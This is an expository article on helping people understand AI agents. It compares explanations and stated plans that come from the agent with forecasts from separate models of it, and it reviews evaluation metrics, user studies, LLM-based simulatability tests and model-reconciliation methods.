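# Explanations from AI Agents and Predictions from Models of Them: Which Better Helps People Understand an Agent

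## Two ways to tell people what an AI agent will do

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Delivery robots and game-playing programs are agents, and so is a language model that books a trip using a browser and an email account. People who work beside an agent or supervise it need to know roughly what it will do, and designers can help them in two ways. The agent, or software acting on its behalf, can give reasons, intentions or a plan. Or a separate model can predict the agent's behaviour, and an interface can show the prediction. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, has dealt mostly with the motives behind decisions and less with future actions, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*.

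Suppose a person and a delivery robot need to swap ends of a building with two parallel corridors, and neither knows which corridor the other will take. If both pick the same one, they will meet halfway and one will have to back out. The robot could say, "I am taking the left corridor because the right one is blocked." Instead, a model trained on records of the robot's past trips could draw its likely path on a map on the person's phone. Wang and colleagues consider nearly the same situation, in which a human and a robot must swap places around an obstacle, and propose drawing the robot's path.

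Even when the sentence and the line agree on the route, they give people different information. The sentence includes the fact that the right-hand corridor is blocked. Someone who hears it will wait, or at least look before going down that corridor, whereas someone who sees only a line through the left one will naturally go right and may walk into the blockage. The line can also show the next three turns, which the sentence doesn't cover.

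The robot's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. Given the map, its own position and the person's, the policy outputs "forward" or "turn left". A *communicated explanation* is any reason, intention or plan that the agent, or a system speaking for it, conveys to a person, such as the sentence about the blocked corridor. A communicated explanation that lists the steps the agent intends to take ("left corridor, past the lifts, stop at room 12") is a *stated plan*. A *model-based prediction* is a forecast computed from a model of the agent, of its surroundings, or of both, such as the line on the phone.

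Many agents have no plan to report, so people cannot always find out what a robot will do by asking it. Developers often train agents by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Such a network may output only a single small action at each time step, and it may contain no item labelled "left corridor" that anyone could read out. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the agent as a black box and train a separate model on its recorded behaviour. They tested this approach in a cooperative cooking game.

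A forecast can also use a model of the surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' notation for two players, *S* is the set of possible states, *A* is the set of joint actions (one from each player), and a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the next state. A *world model* is a learned approximation of *T*. With a model of the policy and a world model, a designer can compute a path one step at a time. The policy model predicts the robot's next action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the process repeats from there. Because *T* takes both players' actions, the forecast also requires an assumption about what the person will do. If she turns into the left corridor herself, a path computed two seconds earlier may already be wrong.

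### Three questions a user may have

The person in the building may want to know why the robot turned left, what it will do next, or what it would do if someone cleared the right-hand corridor. The drawn path shows only what the robot will do next. The spoken sentence explains why it turned and also indicates what it will do for the next few seconds.

The explanation is a less direct guide to what the robot would do if the right-hand corridor were clear. Most listeners would reasonably guess that it would take that corridor, but the robot might prefer the left one anyway because its charging point is there. A developer can also run a model of the robot on a map with the blockage removed and see which way the path goes. The result is reliable only if the past trips used to build the model included enough days when both corridors were open.

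A standard on transparency for autonomous systems treats these questions separately. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades what a robot offers its end users from 0 to 5. A user manual meets level 1 and an interactive simulation meets level 2. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" Level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if … ?", so the owner of a care robot could ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. The draft leaves level 5 undefined. None of the levels requires an answer to "what will you do next?", and the user levels don't build on one another, so a robot could reach level 4 without ever showing its user which corridor it is about to enter. The IEEE, an engineering institute, published the finished document in March 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*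 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

### Situation awareness and the transparency levels

Human-factors researchers have an older way of sorting what a person needs to know, called *situation awareness*. The usual definition, which comes from Mica Endsley and is repeated in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and "projection of their status in the near future". The idea first drew attention in aviation, when cockpit automation spread and pilots needed to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. For the person in the building, perception means noticing that the robot has turned towards the left corridor, comprehension means understanding that it is avoiding a blockage, and projection means expecting it to come out at her end shortly.

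*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, lists what an interface should show to support a person's situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds projected outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues say that theirs need not. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning.

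Later schemes kept the three levels but moved some of their contents. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, tie each level to a question a user might ask and extend level 3 to cover what the system would do in other circumstances. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, group planned actions with predicted outcomes.

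| Scheme | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Place of the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Current state, goals, proposed actions | Reasoning and constraints | Projected outcomes, chance of success, uncertainty | Level 1 |
| Sanneman and Shah | What the system did or is doing | Why, including its goals | What it will do next or would do in other conditions | Level 1 as a planner's output; level 3 while the agent is carrying it out |
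| Li and colleagues | Current system state | Goals, constraints, decision logic | Planned actions, predicted outcomes | Level 3 |

All three schemes put the agent's reasoning at level 2 and forecasts at level 3. They differ over where to put plans and goals. Chen and colleagues place goals at level 1, while the two later schemes place them at level 2. Sanneman and Shah also argue for separating reasons from forecasts. A person who asks "why?" usually has a particular alternative in mind (why left and not right?), and a good answer addresses it. That answer covers one decision and perhaps one part of how the system works, so it may not help her predict what the system will do at the next junction.

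The experimental evidence supports this division, though less neatly than one would expect from the tables of levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot through four displays in turn. The simplest display showed the robot's status and goal. Each of the others added to the one before: first the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time, then projections of its resource use and arrival time, and finally uncertainty. People predicted the robot's future state better with the projections than with either of the two simpler displays, and adding uncertainty did not improve their predictions further.

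Two details limit what a designer can conclude from this. Each display added to the previous one, so the experiment measured what projections add to reasons but didn't test projections alone. The projections also came from the robot's own reasoning process, so they were information the robot communicated rather than predictions from an outside model. Surprisingly, participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included projections than when it showed only status and motive. Seeing where an action leads apparently helps people work out its purpose.

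The most realistic recent evidence comes from a self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the last stage of the car's planner so that it scores human-readable concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", and then ranks possible paths using only those scores. They showed 100 people online replays of drives recorded on public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the concept scores, while a control group saw placeholder information about the car's motion. In surprising events, such as an unnecessary stop, the scores improved comprehension ("Why is the AV doing that?") by 0.996 standard deviations and projection ("What would the AV do if ...?") by 0.606. In unsurprising events, the scores made no significant difference to either.

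So reasons help people predict what a system will do, at least when it does something odd. Comprehension improved more than projection, as the levels would suggest, but the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap, and the projection questions were about changed conditions. No one in the study saw a forecast, so the study can't show whether one would have helped more.

There is also a conceptual reason to separate making sense of behaviour from predicting it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, start from the observer's model of the agent, meaning what she takes its goals and abilities to be. They call a plan explicable if it is close to what she would expect given the goal, and predictable if she can tell which of the possible plans the agent is following. If both corridors are clear and equally short, either route is explicable, but she can't tell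 which one the robot will take until it turns, so a line showing its route would help. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. In one of their examples, a robot takes a roundabout path because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm can see where the robot is going once it has set off, but the path makes no sense to her, and a sentence about the arm would help.

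### Telling the two approaches apart

Stated plans blur the border between explanations and predictions. A stated plan is a communicated explanation because it comes from the agent, but it is useful to the listener as a prediction. Li and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that projects its intended path onto the floor. A passer-by could not distinguish that line from one drawn by a model trained on the robot's past rounds. People can't identify the source from the wording either, because software can turn any forecast into a sentence. "The robot will take the left corridor" may come from the robot's route planner or from a statistical model of its habits.

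Sorting by effect on the user does not separate reasons from forecasts either. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) defines its third level as explanation that enables the user to predict future behaviour. A reason that has this effect would be grouped with a forecast, although the two have different origins and can fail for different reasons.

A more useful distinction is whether the source is the agent or a model of it. If the line on the floor is the route the robot's planner has selected, it is a stated plan. If it comes from a model fitted to last month's trips, it is a model-based prediction, even if the robot's loudspeaker reads it out in the first person. The difference matters as soon as something changes. When the robot replans around a spilled bucket, a stated plan can change immediately, but an outside model can only respond to what it observes,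 and the data it was fitted to may not include a bucket.

Developers usually check a communicated explanation against the goal, constraint or route in the agent's planner. They check a prediction against observed behaviour, such as whether a robot went left. A message can pass one check and fail the other. A robot may report its planned route accurately and then abandon it, and a forecast may be right every time without giving any hint of why the robot acted as it did.

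On a private test track, Kenny and colleagues' car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The concept scores drawn from the car's planner were instead high for "Approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, which was consistent with the planner-based explanation but not with the driver's more natural guess.

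The car stopped safely for a cyclist in every initial test, but the score for "Close to cyclist" in its explanation stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. An emergency braking system had stopped the car each time. A predictor trained on those runs would have correctly forecast that the car would stop, but that forecast alone would have given the driver no reason to be cautious.

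The same car also shows that the source can be hard to identify from outside. In another test, in which the car stopped near parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used a version whose concept classifier runs alongside the planner's final stage and has no part in choosing the path. Judged by its source, that classifier is closer to a model of the agent, even though it reads the planner's internal signals and its output looks like a reason. Both versions show the driver percentages next to concept names, so the driver would have to ask the engineers which one is running.

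## Deciding what the user must know and how to test it

A designer choosing between the robot's spoken reason and the line on the phone can find out which works better by testing people who use them. The researcher decides what the user needs to know about the agent, asks her to predict what it will do in situations she has not seen, and compares her predictions with what it does. This measures *simulatability*, or how accurately an observer can predict a system's behaviour. Researchers usually compare simulatability with and without an explanation. Most of the methods come from work on classifiers, programs that sort one input at a time into categories, so they need some adjusting for an agent that acts over many steps.

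### Choosing the question

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes four things a researcher can ask users to identify: the agent's next action, its overall goal, its current sub-goal, and a change in the situation that would make it act differently. In the paper's example, a trained soldier protects farmers from skeletons in a small grid world. A user might be asked whether the soldier will step north, whether its goal is to guard the farmers or only to kill skeletons, whether it is heading for the nearest bridge, or whether moving a farmer three tiles closer would change its next move.

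A user's prediction of the agent's next action is easy to check, but one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands, and users can often guess it. Testing whether users know the agent's goal takes more preparation, because the researcher must train several agents with different rewards so that the right answer is known. Asking about sub-goals suits long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, and researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand.

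The choice of question can also decide which kind of help scores higher. If the question is what the robot will do next, the drawn line already contains an answer, so the test measures little more than whether the forecast is right and the user reads it. Gyevnar and Towers see the same difficulty with explanations, because a next-action test rules out any explanation that mentions the next action. A test with the display on is still fair for someone who will have the display at work, but it doesn't show what she has learned about the robot. To find that out, the researcher has to switch off both the line and the voice and test her in new situations. Running both versions makes sense, since a forecast has an obvious advantage with the display on and a reason may carry over better once it is off.

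### Choosing the situations

The same problem affected early tests of explanations for classifiers. LIME, a common method, fits a simple model around one input and displays the weight of each feature together with the predicted output. Anyone asked to predict the output for that input can read it off the screen. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore showed people explanations for one set of examples and tested them on another.

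*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, also uses test situations that differ systematically from earlier ones. Each question comes from a template with five blanks and fifteen possible phrases for each blank. Some phrases appear only in the test, which makes it harder to succeed by remembering similar cases. For the delivery robot, a researcher could reserve whole floor plans or a type of obstacle for the test.

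Some tests use a *counterfactual*, a changed version of a situation the user has already seen. The size of the change matters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that changing one feature at a time misses the way features interact, while random edits can produce nonsense. Large changes make the answer depend on the model's other beliefs. In an example they take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on what it believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne, Kang and colleagues took their counterfactuals from real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

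These choices greatly affect the scores. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of yes/no questions. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the change was from, say, "all birds" to "some birds", but only 36% when the new question reversed one of the original's assumptions.

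### Asking for the agent's answer and not the right one

In *forward simulation*, the user predicts what the system will do with a new input. Hase and Bansal ran it in four phases. People studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

In *counterfactual simulation*, the user sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. In Hase and Bansal's study, people did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. For the robot, the question would be: "Yesterday the right corridor was blocked and the robot went left. Which corridor would it have taken if the right one had been clear?" *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses another form, in which the user edits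 the input herself and succeeds if the AI's prediction changes.

In either test, people have to predict the agent's answer rather than the correct one. Suppose an agent is right nine times in ten. A user who knows the subject well will score about 0.9 even if she ignores the agent, but she will miss its mistakes, which a supervisor most needs to foresee. An explanation that only teaches the subject will likewise raise a user's score without improving her understanding of the agent. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird-recognition model, therefore counts a prediction as successful if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

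Clear instructions help. Hong and Roth told participants to predict "the robot's" answer and not to give their own. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) asked for two separate estimates, one of the true value and one of the AI's prediction. Choosing test items carefully is safer, because it works even if people forget the instructions. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that always guessing the true label would score 50%. Mills and colleagues used questions with no objective answer, such as moral dilemmas. Similar test items for the robot would be a building where both corridors are equally short, and some mornings when the robot is known to take the longer of two corridors.

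### Scoring the predictions

The simplest measure of how much an explanation helps is the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

A user who starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, however good the explanation. Mayne and colleagues, who scored the self-explanations of 18 language models, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

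Suppose people predict the robot's route correctly in 70 of 100 situations without its explanations and in 79 with them. The gain is 0.09. Since 30 answers were wrong without the explanations, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A normalised gain of 1 means people predict perfectly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations make no difference, and a negative value means they mislead people. The same formulas work for a forecast display.

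Normalised gains become unstable when people already do well. If accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.97, a difference of one answer in a hundred, the normalised gain is −0.5. Reports should therefore include both accuracies alongside the gain.

Plain accuracy also discards information when a forecast is a probability. A predictor that gives the left corridor a 51% chance and one that gives it 99% get the same credit if the robot goes left. The *Brier score* takes the difference into account. It is the squared distance between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

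Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 that the robot will go left scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Because the distance is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. If the robot goes left on 80% of such mornings, a forecast of 0.8 has an average squared distance of 0.16, and a forecast of 1.0 has one of 0.20. Without squaring, the overconfident forecast would score better, averaging 0.20 against 0.32. Mills and colleagues use another proper rule, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare a forecast with the language model's own probability of answering yes. The divergence is zero when the two match.

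A designer can use the Brier score to check whether the predictor's forecasts are good enough to display. The designer can also compare users' own Brier scores with and without the display to check whether seeing the forecasts helps.

### Other outcomes, and why ratings are not enough

People seldom need to predict an agent for its own sake, so researchers measure other outcomes as well:

- **Team performance** is how much work the person and agent complete together, or how well. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as the times the two block each other's way.
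- **Workload** is the mental effort the task takes. Researchers ask people to rate it or use response time as a rough, noisy substitute.
- **Rated understanding and rated trust** are people's own answers on a questionnaire.
- **Reliance** is what people do with the agent's output, for example whether they accept a recommendation.

Users' understanding of an agent, their acceptance of its recommendations and their performance with it can change in different directions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including the wrong ones. A team of a person and an agent can also score well on an easy task even if the person understands nothing about the agent.

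Ratings are easy to collect and often look encouraging. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust, and trust rose more among people whose felt understanding rose more. That would be worrying if the felt understanding were mistaken, and studies that measure both felt and tested understanding suggest that it often is.

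Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

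| What people saw | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although their accuracy with it was the second highest.

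The two displays about the future did best, but this is only weak evidence for forecasts. The study had no group without help, and it tested whether people could identify an agent's goal, not whether they could predict its upcoming moves. Most of the reward forecast's advantage also came from one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal had negative rewards in its forecast, so people could recognise it from the minus sign.

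In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 people recruited online to rate how well they understood a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale after people saw explanations of how each feature affected the prediction. They then answered eight prediction questions and got 2.66 right on average, against 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test barely changed their ratings, but seeing their results lowered the average to 3.64, below its level before they saw any explanations.

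Hong and Roth found a similar gap for language models. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalised gain of about 0.05. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail. One read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

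Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether they would answer correctly, although their data don't rule out a weak link. Ratings can show which display people prefer and might agree to use, but not whether those people will know what the robot is about to do.

### What to compare the help with

People's scores after seeing explanations mean little without a comparison. At minimum, a study needs a group that gets no help but is otherwise treated the same, with the same examples and time. Hase and Bansal's design is careful but has a small gap. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but in the forward test people also studied the 16 examples a second time. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much the extra study contributed.

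The results from *ALMANACS* show why this control matters. Mills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the answers of two small language models using four kinds of explanation. For one model, the average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.10 with explanations, slightly better than the 0.11 of a simple statistical model. GPT-4 also scored 0.10 without explanations, so a comparison with the statistical model alone could have made the explanations look modestly helpful. For the other model, GPT-4 scored 0.08 to 0.10 with explanations and 0.08 without them.

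A forecast display needs a further control, because a line on a map may make people slow down and look at the robot more often, and that alone could prevent collisions. Showing one group random lines lets the researcher separate this effect from the effect of the information, as Wang and colleagues did in their cooking game. For explanations, placeholder information serves as the control, as in Kenny and colleagues' study of the self-driving car.

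Comparing a reason directly with a forecast also requires a control for content. The robot's sentence uses words and mentions the blockage, while the drawn line does neither. If people do better with the sentence, either difference could be responsible. A third group could see the line on a map with the blockage marked. If that group does as well as the group that heard the sentence, the useful part was knowing about the blockage, and the designer can present it in whichever form is easier to produce or quicker to read.

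### Language models in place of users

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the users' task and compared the results with those of human studies. More recent work often gives the explanation to a language model and asks it to predict the other model's answers. Mills and colleagues found GPT-4 broadly consistent with people at this task, but because of some disagreements, they recommended using it to complement human tests rather than replace them.

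Hong and Roth's results give more reason for caution. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Explanations also helped the language models far more than they helped people. Averaged over three explained models, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. The human participants' accuracy rose by 0.02, though they saw only GPT-4's explanations.

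In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined how such substitutes use explanations. They used classifiers for six collections of text, including film reviews and short biographies. In each trial, a language model read a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 example texts with the classifier's labels. It then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 more texts. Some versions added explanations in the form of word weights, written justifications or "concepts" (groups of words tied to patterns inside the classifier). The classifier had mislabelled half of the selected texts. The team repeated this with 50 random selections and four language models.

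For three of the four models, average accuracy was about 0.64 to 0.68 with or without explanations. Concepts generally raised it by one to three percentage points, and written justifications did not reliably improve it. The fourth and weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

The language models could often do the task with almost no information. On several collections they scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the names of the classes. Always giving the correct label would score 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the language models and the classifier found some of the same texts confusing. On film reviews, the language models given only the class names were judging the reviews themselves, so they identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier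 only about half the time.

The quality of the explanation made little difference. For one set of medical biographies, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly solve the task directly, but do not claim that they never use the explanations. The clearest gains came from a collection with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task is harder to solve directly.

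An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the language model has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that only links each code to its real name and says nothing about how the classifier decides. With the names hidden, this explanation scored 0.022 higher than the best genuine concept method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. Hiding the names had therefore let explanations score well by revealing the labels. Removing the names from the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a word like "scalpel" also reveals "surgeon".

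Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, and always adding an empty explanation that leaks the labels, to check whether the real explanations do better. They also recommend using several language models, preferably strong ones, and reporting each model's results separately, with enough repetitions to calculate effect sizes and statistical significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that the models can't solve them from prior knowledge.

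The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters, and none of the models used step-by-step reasoning, so today's strongest models may follow explanations better. But they are also better at solving the task directly. A language model that can plan the best route through a building may predict an efficient robot's route very well without reading its explanation. The test should therefore include mornings when the robot takes a worse route, and people should answer at least some of the same questions.

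## Producing an explanation or a stated plan

How a designer produces an explanation depends on how the agent is built. The delivery robot may have a route planner that outputs a list of steps, a neural network that outputs one movement at a time, or a language model that writes text as it works. A planner's steps are the easiest to communicate, because software can use a template to turn each one into a sentence, such as "I will enter the left corridor" or "I will pass the lifts". Together, these sentences form a stated plan. Few people will listen to forty steps, so the designer still has to choose which ones to mention.

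### Choosing which steps to mention

The obvious choice is to read the steps out in order. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, instead choose the steps that would most correct the user's expectations. Their software estimates how probable the user thinks the robot's actual plan and goal are, and measures her misunderstanding as

gap = −log *P*(actual plan and goal)

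The gap is zero when she is certain of the right answer. The best message is the one that reduces it most.

Suppose the robot is going to room 12, but the user thinks it is equally likely to be going to any of four rooms, including room 12, and the plans for all four are equally long. The gap is then 2 bits. "I will leave the lobby" is part of all four plans, so it leaves the gap at 2 bits. "I will enter the left corridor" is part of two plans and cuts the gap to 1 bit. "I will put the parcel down in room 12" is part of only the true plan and cuts the gap to 0. The most informative steps are usually those that achieve the goal, and these tend to come late in the plan.

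Persiani and Hellström tested this with ten people and 12 simulated warehouse scenes. A robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read its plan one step at a time and guessed its goal from three options, or said they didn't know. When the most informative steps came first, they were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. To reach the same accuracy, they needed about half the plan when the steps were in reverse order and almost all of it when they were in plan order.

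The study compared three orderings of the same steps, and its test covered only the goal. Plan order could well be better for someone standing in the robot's way, who may care more about its next turn than about room 12. The method also assumes that the user knows the robot's possible actions and goals as fully as they are specified in its software.

Stating a plan also requires the agent to have one, and a network trained by reinforcement learning may not. A developer could run the network in a simulator and report the steps it takes there, but that would be a prediction of the agent's behavior rather than a statement of its plan.

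### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A person who hears "I am taking the left corridor" may still think the robot has made a mistake if she believes that the right one is clear. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from this kind of disagreement. A planning model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with each action's cost, requirements and effects. The robot plans with one such model and the user judges its plan by another. In *model reconciliation*, the explanation is a smallest set of corrections to her model after which the robot's plan is the best plan in her model too:

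*C*(π, *M*) = *C**(*M*)

Here *M* is the user's model after the corrections, *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of the robot's plan π in that model, and *C**(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in *M*.

On a small map, the search works as follows. The robot has to get from the lobby to room 12. The right corridor would take 4 minutes, the left corridor 6 and the yard 9, but a fallen shelf blocks the right corridor, so the robot plans to go left. The user's model differs from the robot's in three facts:

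- **A:** the shelf blocks the right corridor.
- **B:** someone has unlocked a door in the left corridor, which she thinks is still locked.
- **C:** the charger in the lobby is broken.

The software starts with her uncorrected model, then tries single corrections, then pairs. Each time, it works out which route would look best to her.

| Corrections | Right | Left | Yard | Best route in her model |
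|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Impossible | 9 | Right |
| A | Impossible | Impossible | 9 | Yard |
| B | 4 | 6 | 9 | Right |
| C | 4 | Impossible | 9 | Right |
| A and B | Impossible | 6 | 9 | Left |

If she hears only about the shelf, she will expect the robot to use the yard, and if she hears only about the door, she will still think the right corridor is two minutes shorter. With both facts, she will also judge the left corridor to be the best route, so the search stops. The robot can say, "The right corridor is blocked and the door in the left one is open." The explanation leaves out the charger because it doesn't affect the route. The search only allows corrections that agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't use a falsehood to persuade her.

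Each row of the table is a new planning problem, and *n* differences can combine in 2ⁿ ways. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) timed a related search on six standard planning problems. The search took 1 to 45 seconds with two differences between the models and 53 seconds to 93 minutes with ten, which is too long for a robot waiting in a corridor. Several explanations may also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value formally equivalent corrections differently.

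The smallest explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this will think tucking the arm is a waste of time, and telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, avoids this problem because no further true fact about the robot will make the plan look wrong.

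### The search-and-rescue studies

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside had the map from before the disaster.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they marked changes on the commander's map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. The 12 people who received no other instruction mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other 10, whom the researchers asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. People can evidently find such explanations on small maps, but they don't limit themselves to them unless asked. Some participants also wrote notes, such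 as a comparison of the plan's cost with another route's. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with the robot's plan drawn on them and had to say whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly, even when the explanation covered only the actions in the plan. Some of these explanations could show that the plan would work but not that it was the best. So people seem to have used the content of the explanations rather than taking any explanation as a sign of a good plan.

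Every participant could ask for an explanation, so the study compared kinds of explanation but doesn't show how many mistakes the explanations prevented. Participants also evaluated a plan they could see, which is a different task from predicting one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but every plan they saw was workable, so the study can't show whether they would have trusted a faulty robot less.

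### When the robot guesses the user's beliefs wrongly

Model reconciliation needs the planner's full model and an equally detailed model of what the user believes. The original method takes the user's model as given, but in practice software has to estimate it. A wrong estimate produces an explanation that doesn't address what the user misunderstands. Suppose the user also thinks, wrongly, that the yard takes only 5 minutes. If the software's model of her leaves this out, the robot will offer the same two corrections, and she will wonder why it isn't using the yard.

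One remedy, described in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), is to compute a single explanation that works for several possible user models. This explanation may have to include facts that a particular user already knows. Another remedy is to let the user name the route she expected. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the corrections then only have to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as that route. The explanation can be shorter, but she may then name another route.

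A question can reveal what the user believes. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare users' questions with the records of a robot arm on a wheelchair. If a user asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup, she presumably thinks the arm has detected a greenish cup. The software checks whether the robot's records include that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object, and which requirement of the action is unmet. It reports the first mismatch it finds.

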